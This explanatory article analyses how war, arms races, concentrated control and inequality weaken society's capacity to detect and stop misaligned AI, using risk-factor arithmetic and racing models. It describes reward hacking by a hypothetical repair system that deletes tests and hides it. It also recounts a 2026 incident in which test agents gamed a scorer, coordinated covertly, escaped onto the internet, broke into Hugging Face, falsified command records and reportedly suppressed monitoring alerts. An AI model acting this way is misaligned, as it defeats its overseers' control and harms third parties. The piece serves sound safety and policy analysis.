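# How war, arms races and inequality weaken society's capacity to stop misaligned AI

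## Misaligned AI, misuse and risk factors

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It can do serious harm that nobody asked for. Most researchers in AI safety try to prevent this by training systems to have the right goals. Others study whether people would notice that a system had gone wrong, believe the warning and act on it in time, and whether war, arms races and very unequal power would leave them less able to do so.

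### How a system comes to have the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. During training, the system produces some behaviour, a scoring rule rates it, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The trained system therefore does whatever scored well, which may not be what the developers intended.

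Suppose a firm trains a system to repair faulty software. The firm cannot pay an engineer to read every repair, so it awards a point whenever the program passes its automated tests. During training, the system deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and it gets the point because the program now passes. After enough rounds of this, the system aims to pass the tests, and honest repair is only one way to do that.

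Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) names it as one source of misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as another. In goal misgeneralisation, the scoring rule may be sound, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training. If the firm had paid engineers to check every repair, and every practice program had come with thorough tests, a system that aimed to pass tests would have scored as well as one that aimed to make repairs. Nobody could have told the two apart by their scores until one of them met a program with poor tests.

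A system that deletes tests is a nuisance, but it could be dangerous if it were far more capable, worked for weeks without supervision and had access to the firm's computers. If the engineers discover the deleted tests, they will retrain the system and fewer tests will pass, so hiding the deletions serves its goal. So does copying itself to a machine that the engineers do not control, or collecting passwords that might be useful later. This behavior would look roughly like a hostile intruder's, even though no one at the firm meant any harm and the system need not bear anyone malice. A system can reach almost any long-range goal more easily if people do not correct it. Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn" when a system appears aligned during training but shows other priorities once people have deployed it with enough capability.

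"Goal" here means the outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards, and does not imply that the system has feelings or wishes. The worry applies only to systems that plan over many steps and can act on the world. A system that just sorts photographs has no use for concealment, even if it sorts them badly.

### Accident and misuse

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system that works as they want. Accident risk is the risk that a misaligned system causes serious harm that no person intended. The two differ in whose aim the harmful act serves.

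If a government orders an AI system to shut down a neighbouring country's power grid and the system does so, this is misuse, because the blackout serves the government's aim. The government might instead tell the system only to map the grid's weak points. If the system had scored best in training when it demonstrated weaknesses instead of describing them, it might shut the grid down as a demonstration. The harm would then be an accident, because nobody wanted the blackout and it serves a goal that came out of training. People in the neighbouring country could not tell the two cases apart from the blackout itself, and for some time at least, neither could their government.

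Grey and Segerie make a similar distinction. In misuse, they write, the system may function exactly as designed and human intent creates the risk, whereas misalignment causes harm despite good human intentions. The word "good" is slightly too strict, because what matters is whether anyone intended that particular harm. A government that uses AI to map its neighbour's weak points may have bad intentions, but if the AI causes a blackout the government did not want, the blackout is still an accident. The same holds in battle, where soldiers intend to kill. An autonomous weapon that hits the target its commander chose does what the commander intended, but one that attacks the commander's own troops because of something it learned in training does not.

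*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses "accident" more broadly, to mean any glitch, fault or oversight that makes a system behave harmfully in an unexpected way. This includes a broken sensor as well as a wrong goal. The paper also describes structural risk, a category that the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed in 2019, in which AI does harm by the way it "shapes the broader environment". War and inequality affect accident risk in the opposite direction, because they are part of the environment that shapes what happens when an AI system goes wrong. A few cases involve both accident and misuse, such as a criminal's hacking tool that moves on to targets the criminal never chose.

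### Risk factors

The term "risk factor", as used here, comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or unrecoverable collapse. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord explained that people usually sort these dangers into silos (asteroids, pandemics, artificial intelligence), and that while writing the book he came to see factors that cut across them. These factors may pose no existential risk by themselves but raise its overall level. His leading example is war between great powers.

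The idea has an exact form. Let C be a catastrophe within some period and F a condition such as war. The effect of the condition is the difference between the chance of catastrophe with the condition present and the chance with it absent:

P(C | F) − P(C | not F)

F is a risk factor if the difference is positive, and what EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor if it is negative. Peace between great powers would be a security factor. The same subtraction works when C is a catastrophe less severe than an existential one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

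A condition is a risk factor only if it makes catastrophe more likely than it would be in the same world without that condition, other things equal. Merely tending to occur alongside catastrophes is not enough. Ord makes a related distinction in a later piece that revisits the risks in his book. He writes that cuts in emissions lowered the risk from climate change, while evidence that temperature responds less to emissions than scientists had feared only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

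Ord also estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical reading notes, quotes the passage. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so war contributes more than one percentage point, which is more than most of the specific dangers in the book.

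This is a slightly different quantity from the difference defined above. Ord compares today's risk, in which war may or may not come, with the risk in a world where it certainly does not. One equation connects the two:

P(C) − P(C | not F) = P(F) × [P(C | F) − P(C | not F)]

On Ord's figures, the left side of the equation is about 1.7 percentage points, a fall from 16.7% to 15%. How much a war itself would add to the risk depends on how likely war is. If the chance of a great power war during the century were one in three, the risk would be 20% in a century with such a war and 15% in a century without, a difference of five points. If the chance were 80%, the difference would be about two points. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates a one in three chance of such a war before 2050. It also reaches 80% for the next eighty years by simply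 extending the historical rate of two such wars a century. Neither period matches Ord's hundred years, so the sums only illustrate the equation, but they show that a condition can add substantially to the total risk either because it is very dangerous or because it is very likely.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. *A critique of The Precipice* finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and its four writers could not agree whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. Another reason not to apply Ord's tenth to AI is that it covers every existential danger, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and he does not say in the passage what share of it comes from misaligned systems. The definition can still be used without the number. Calling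 war a risk factor for AI accidents requires good reason to think that the difference is positive and some idea of whether it is large.

The direct cause of a catastrophe does the damage, while a risk factor makes the damage more likely to occur or to go uncontained. This distinction is more useful than the standard vocabulary of risk management, which blurs the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, defines a risk source as anything that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk, which includes both a war and a misaligned system.

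Soviet biological weapons illustrate both a direct cause of harm and a risk factor. According to 80,000 Hours, the Soviet Union kept developing them for decades after it signed the 1972 convention against them, because it wanted a military advantage. Nobody used the agents in combat, but some escaped from research facilities and killed dozens of people. The escaped agents directly caused those deaths, while rivalry with the United States was the risk factor, even without any fighting between the two countries.

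A nuclear war could itself be the catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war at between 0.05% and 2% over the next century. War can also be a risk factor, a condition under which something else goes wrong, and only this role bears on misaligned AI.

### The conditions

Five conditions may be risk factors of this kind. War is armed conflict between states, and rivalry is lasting hostility in which governments prepare for war or treat each other's gains as losses. 80,000 Hours argues that high tension between rivals is dangerous even if no war follows, partly because it may lead governments to neglect safety in order to develop technology faster.

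In an arms race, rivals build up the same kind of capability because each fears falling behind. The part that matters most for accidents is racing, which means giving up safety for speed because a rival might get there first. The rivals can be companies as well as states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think a race between a state and a company is conceivable and one between companies may already be under way, though they doubt that a race involving a company would lead directly to armed conflict.

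Military pressure to deploy pushes armed forces to field AI systems, including weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before anyone has shown that the systems are reliable. Concentrated control means that one or very few firms or states decide how frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is built, used and inspected. Economic inequality is a wide gap in income and wealth between people or countries, and it often brings a gap in political influence.

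Grey and Segerie classify some of these conditions differently. They call race dynamics a "risk amplifier", which is close to Ord's risk factor, but list the concentration of power among the systemic risks, as a harm in its own right. It may well be one, since people can object to extreme wealth or a monopoly on AI for reasons unrelated to accidents. Those reasons do not bear on whether either condition makes a misaligned system harder to stop. Ord comes closer to that question in his remarks to Fitch, where he suggests that the social pressures created by mass unemployment might reduce humanity's capacity to confront particular existential risks.

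### The argument

The case for treating all five as risk factors for AI accidents runs as follows.

1. Whether a misaligned AI system does serious harm depends partly on stopping capacity, which is society's ability to notice the system, identify its source, pass on the warning, decide to stop it and carry the decision out.
2. War and rivalry, arms races, military pressure to deploy, concentrated control and economic inequality each lower stopping capacity.
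3. None of these conditions makes dangerous misaligned systems so much rarer or weaker that the loss of stopping capacity ceases to matter.
4. Therefore each of them raises accident risk, and does so in addition to any misuse it encourages.

Let m be the chance that a dangerous misaligned system arises in some period, and s the chance that people stop it before it does serious harm. Accident risk is then m × (1 − s). The first premise is that s depends on how well society is organised to respond. Someone who thinks a sufficiently capable system would defeat any response will put s near zero even in peacetime, so war could not lower it much. The second premise is that the five conditions reduce s. The third, which usually goes unstated, is that m does not fall enough to compensate. The conclusion does not follow without this premise, because a long war might destroy the factories that make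 advanced computer chips and so delay dangerous systems by many years.

Small changes in s can have a large effect on accident risk. As a hypothetical example, if m is 10% and s falls from 90% to 80%, society still stops four out of five dangerous systems, but the share it fails to stop doubles from 10% to 20%, so accident risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

The second premise combines five claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, war might stop countries from warning each other about misaligned AI even if economic inequality makes little difference. The claim about concentrated control is the least obvious of the five, because a single developer has no rival to race against and might find it easier to halt its own system.

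Misuse enters the argument only at the last step. A government at war has more reason to use AI against its enemies, and a firm with no competitors has more opportunity to use AI against the public interest. These harms are deliberate, and a treaty or law can forbid them. The accident risk in the conclusion would remain even if every government and company obeyed and used AI only for purposes it could defend in public. If the premises hold, the five conditions would still make it more likely that a system nobody wanted goes unstopped.

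## What it takes to detect and stop a misaligned system

Society's capacity to stop a misaligned system has five parts: noticing the system, identifying its source, passing on the warning, deciding to stop it and carrying out that decision. A failure at any one of them can leave the system running.

An incident in July 2026 tested all five. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others to use. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered this.

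### The five links

The developer is usually best placed to notice trouble, because it can watch a system before anyone else uses it. To do this, it needs logs of what the system does, a record of the system's written reasoning if there is one, and staff or software to read them. Developers also test systems before release, but this has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Outsiders mostly notice a system once it has reached them, as a bank would if money began leaving its accounts.

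Attribution means working out which system caused an event, who runs it and whether anyone ordered it. Today the victim's and the developer's security staff do most of this work. The victim can see what happened to its own computers and the developer can see what it asked its system to do, so they usually need to trust each other enough to compare records. A government that wrongly concludes that a rival ordered an attack may retaliate when it should be helping to shut down the system responsible.

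A warning has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it. Inside a company, that may mean getting an engineer's observation to the head of security. Between companies or countries, it requires a known point of contact and some confidence that the sender is telling the truth. In the United States, developers have largely decided for themselves what to disclose. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an opinion essay from earlier in 2026, Goldstein wrote that the country had no federal reporting and disclosure standards for AI safety and security.

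Whoever decides to stop a system needs the authority to do so and enough evidence to justify the disruption. At a developer, on-call staff may decide whether to end one test, while executives decide whether to withdraw a model. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Agreeing in advance what to do in case of doubt can make the decision easier. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

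To stop a misaligned system, the people who control the computers need to be able to end every running copy, cancel any passwords it has collected and remove whatever it has left on other machines. This is hard for a large developer, which can have tens of thousands of agents running at once. OpenAI reported only after the July incident that it was building tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of agent or task.

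### Multiplying the links

If each link holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If each link has a 0.8 chance of holding, the product is 0.33. This product is the s in the earlier formula for accident risk, m × (1 − s). If m is again 10%, the risk is about 4.1% in the first case and 6.7% in the second. To stop nine dangerous systems out of ten, society would need each link to hold about 98% of the time.

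A single weak link can do as much damage as a general decline. If four links stay at 0.9 and the fifth falls to 0.5, the product is again 0.33. A war that left monitoring and shutdown tools intact but stopped countries from believing each other's warnings could therefore lower s a lot. All these figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how often the links hold.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg use a related scheme that divides defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, whereas a chain fails if any one link does. The layers' chances of failure therefore multiply. If each layer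 failed one time in five, independently of the others, the chance of extinction would be 0.8%.

Training systems to have the right goals is part of prevention. The five links are mostly part of response, although catching a system before it has harmed anyone is also prevention. Resilience matters once a link has failed. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week will lose fewer patients if an AI system disables its network, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong.

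However, the layers can fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also distinguish controlling AI systems from recovering after a catastrophe, and warn that both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. If bombing has destroyed a country's power stations and telephone exchanges, it will be harder both to stop a misaligned system and to recover from what it does.

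### Where the multiplication misleads

The multiplication is exact if each figure is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones held. Multiplying five separate averages gives the wrong answer because the links tend to be strong or weak at the same time.

Suppose the world is calm half the time and in crisis the other half, and each of the chain's five links holds 98% of the time in calm periods but only 62% in a crisis. The whole chain then holds about 90% of the time in calm periods and 9% in a crisis, which averages 50%. This is better protection than the 33% we would get by multiplying the links' average reliability of 80%, but about nine in ten failures happen during a crisis. War could be such a crisis, since it can weaken monitoring, communication and decision-making at once.

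Some defences also run in parallel. When two teams watch for trouble and each would catch it 80% of the time, at least one will catch it 96% of the time if their failures are independent. With the other four links at 0.8, this raises s from 0.33 to 0.39. But if both teams read the same logs and the system has altered them, the second team adds almost nothing.

People can sometimes skip steps as well. A company can disconnect its computers from the internet without knowing who is attacking them. That protects the company but leaves a misaligned system free to try somewhere else. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, for catastrophes in general, blocking one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but claims about the total risk must also consider other pathways and shared vulnerabilities.

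Society may get more than one chance to stop a misaligned system. If it makes three independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Later attempts help only if the system has not already done serious harm and has not become better at hiding.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what they could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages through shared software. They also got onto the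 internet and entered Hugging Face's systems by using flaws in its software and login details that other people had left exposed online.

The intrusion resembles the earlier example of the software-repair system that deletes failing tests. It also fits the definition of an accident, since no person wanted it. It did not raise the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check on how they had found their answers, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check.

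OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI sees signs of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared software, and take it offline |
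| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and takes measures to contain the agents |
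| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but its response failed at a different step each time. In late May, a team noticed the agents' messages and internet use, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the messages or understand their significance. On 27 June, staff noticed the activity and traced it to its source, but made the wrong decision. On 5 July they acted, but treated the problem mainly as a security flaw in one piece of software. They rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents had found another way out. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

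Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the agents' developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intruder that same week, largely with its own AI. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. The alert concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents had meanwhile turned to, rather than the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data.

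Attribution took longer than detection. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* discussed which kind of model "the attackers" might have used, as though people were behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that, as of 20 July, the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

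The two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords because it knew an intruder had taken them. Its records also contained an internet address that belonged to OpenAI. The comparison took less than a day, but it depended on both companies being willing to talk, and hostile governments might not be.

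OpenAI acted quickly after the 19 July alert but needed several attempts to complete the shutdown. It began to stop the hacking test that day and blocked it from running at all on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the group of models most involved was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But the claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, and a future system may fail in a way nobody has thought to look for.

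People stopped the agents, and the damage was small for an intrusion of this size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. But this was not a hard case, because the agents put little effort into avoiding people. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A system trying to stay hidden would probably have left fewer signs in May and June. The main lesson is that ordinary confusion inside one company, in peacetime, was enough to break the chain several times.

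### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

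They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

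The investigators could not run the unreleased model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. These limits left out most of the missed warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's network. The agreement governing the investigation also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well OpenAI responded. So the best independent evidence covers what the agents did, while the account of why people failed to stop them comes mostly from OpenAI.

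Even the evidence on the agents has gaps. In more than 7% of the records, an agent had deliberately made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages or rewritten their records afterwards, but could not rule it out.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. This is an example of defences failing together, because a model that helps to cause an incident may also give an unreliable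 analysis of it, yet investigators may have no other way to get through the evidence in time.

### Preparedness and the law

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, five months before the intrusion. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models during 2025. Most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature", with significant gaps in the evidence.

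A voluntary system depends on companies to warn others about their own failures. Companies sometimes do, and OpenAI published far more about the July intrusion than it had to. But it is hard for outsiders to learn of failures that companies don't disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. If the agency that runs a website learns of an intrusion only from the developer, it cannot check what the intruder took or close the way in until the developer reports it.

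California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes this a central complaint in a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. The larger figure does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. Bonta also claims that the Hugging Face intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). This claim is compatible with everyone's agreement that nobody intended the attack, because an accident can be foreseeable.

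Another of the state's allegations concerns a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state alleges that an agent escaped from its restricted environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, the company had become much better at noticing problems but was still slow to decide and act.

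The other allegation appears in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), where Bonta writes that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A system that can do this hinders the people who would identify what caused the event, pass on the warning and decide what to do, because they all depend on those alerts.

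Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's unfair competition law. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. It has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its systems from within.

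A court can order a company to keep better records or install shutdown tools, and the prospect of penalties may persuade other companies to do so without an order. But California filed its suit four months after an attack that lasted about two and a half days. The law can help companies prepare for the next incident, but it is far too slow to help stop one already under way.

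## Why an arms race lowers spending on safety

Safety work competes with progress for a developer's limited money, computing power and time. An engineer who spends a month building a tool to read agents' logs does not spend that month on the next model. Losing that month matters more to the developer if a rival might reach something valuable first. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study when this reasoning holds.

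### Competition, racing and arms races

The economist Wioletta Dziuda, in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, argues that competition often benefits consumers but can reward cutting corners when the gains from being first are enormous. Ordinary competition often makes products safer. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses customers to its rivals and has to compensate the people it injures, so it has reason to test them. In a race, however, arriving first is worth far more than arriving second, and a failure may harm everyone, including people who took no part in the race.

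States can have an arms race without racing to develop anything new. Two governments may compete by building more missiles of a design their engineers have understood for decades. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this kind of build-up from a race to be first with a new technology, where the development itself can cause a disaster.

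Racing can raise m as well as lower s in the formula for accident risk, m × (1 − s). A developer in a hurry may train its systems less carefully, so that more of them turn out misaligned, and may also assign fewer people to monitor them. The models below mostly combine careful training and monitoring into a single quantity called safety. A long war might reduce accident risk by delaying powerful systems, but racing is unlikely to do so because it tends to bring them sooner.

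### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

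c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which will rarely decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often will if they range from 0 to 1.

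Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.8 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so the extra percentage point is worth about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut.

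The two teams keep cutting safety until both reach 0.5, the point where a further cut would hurt a team as much as it helps. The chance of disaster is then 50%, so each team has a 25% chance of winning with an AI that works, compared with 50% if both had stayed at full safety. Both teams are worse off by their own standards, even though neither miscalculated.

In this case, the equilibrium safety level for any number of teams (n) is µ/(e × n), capped at 1. It falls with more teams or more enmity (e) and rises with the importance of ability (µ). The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas under three assumptions about what the teams know.

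| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Additional teams make every case in the table more dangerous, but they can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

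Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level in proportion to it. With two teams and an enmity of 1, that level is half the team's capability. The strongest possible team therefore chooses 0.5, the level every team chose when none knew its own capability, and weaker teams choose less.

If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and its safety level is 0.6. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The runner-up would then have almost a 30% chance of building a successful AI, which it prefers to certain defeat if its enmity is 1. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, because the runner-up could then win only by abandoning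 all precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Emery and colleagues argue that the result on knowledge depends on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They add luck, so that a small lead makes winning only slightly more likely, and find that public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge. Teams still race hard when they learn they are close, but this effect becomes smaller than the drop in competition when they learn they are far apart.

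The other assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When the losers' systems can also do harm, the race generally becomes more dangerous. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and every team has some reason to rely on the others' precautions instead of paying for its own. Dropping this assumption brings the model closer to the problem of misaligned AI, because a developer in third place can also lose control of a system.

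### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, every new team has its own capability, so adding teams also adds resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that competition can be dangerous even if total resources stay the same. In its model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives.

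Splitting an industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In a made-up example, a single firm with 100 engineers might assign 50 to safety, while four firms with 25 engineers each might assign only five apiece. Only 20 of the industry's 100 engineers would then work on safety.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

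Racing to build AGI can be rational for a firm even when the winner expects a loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and that otherwise the firm that built it gains 100. The winner's expected loss is 20, because a 60% chance of gaining 100 does not make up for a 40% chance of losing 200. A firm that stays out while others race has an expected loss of 80, because it faces the same risk without the possible gain. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if others are racing, each firm would rather win than stay out.

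Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer depends on the same cutoff. In a market with few firms, they may make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work while also developing faster. With more firms than the cutoff, the effect on safety reverses. A government that limits every firm's access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small market and less dangerous in a crowded one.

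In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons why laboratories develop AI too fast. Each laboratory wants to win the commercial prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. In his illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

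Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that his laboratories race as fast as those in the scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more informative when used to compare policies. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. In this model, racing raises the risk mainly by leaving too little time to learn how to control each system before the next one arrives, and more computing power for safety only partly makes up for the lost time.

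### When a firm can hide its progress

Self-interest can also restrain a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than one. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

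A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how high the danger is compared with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

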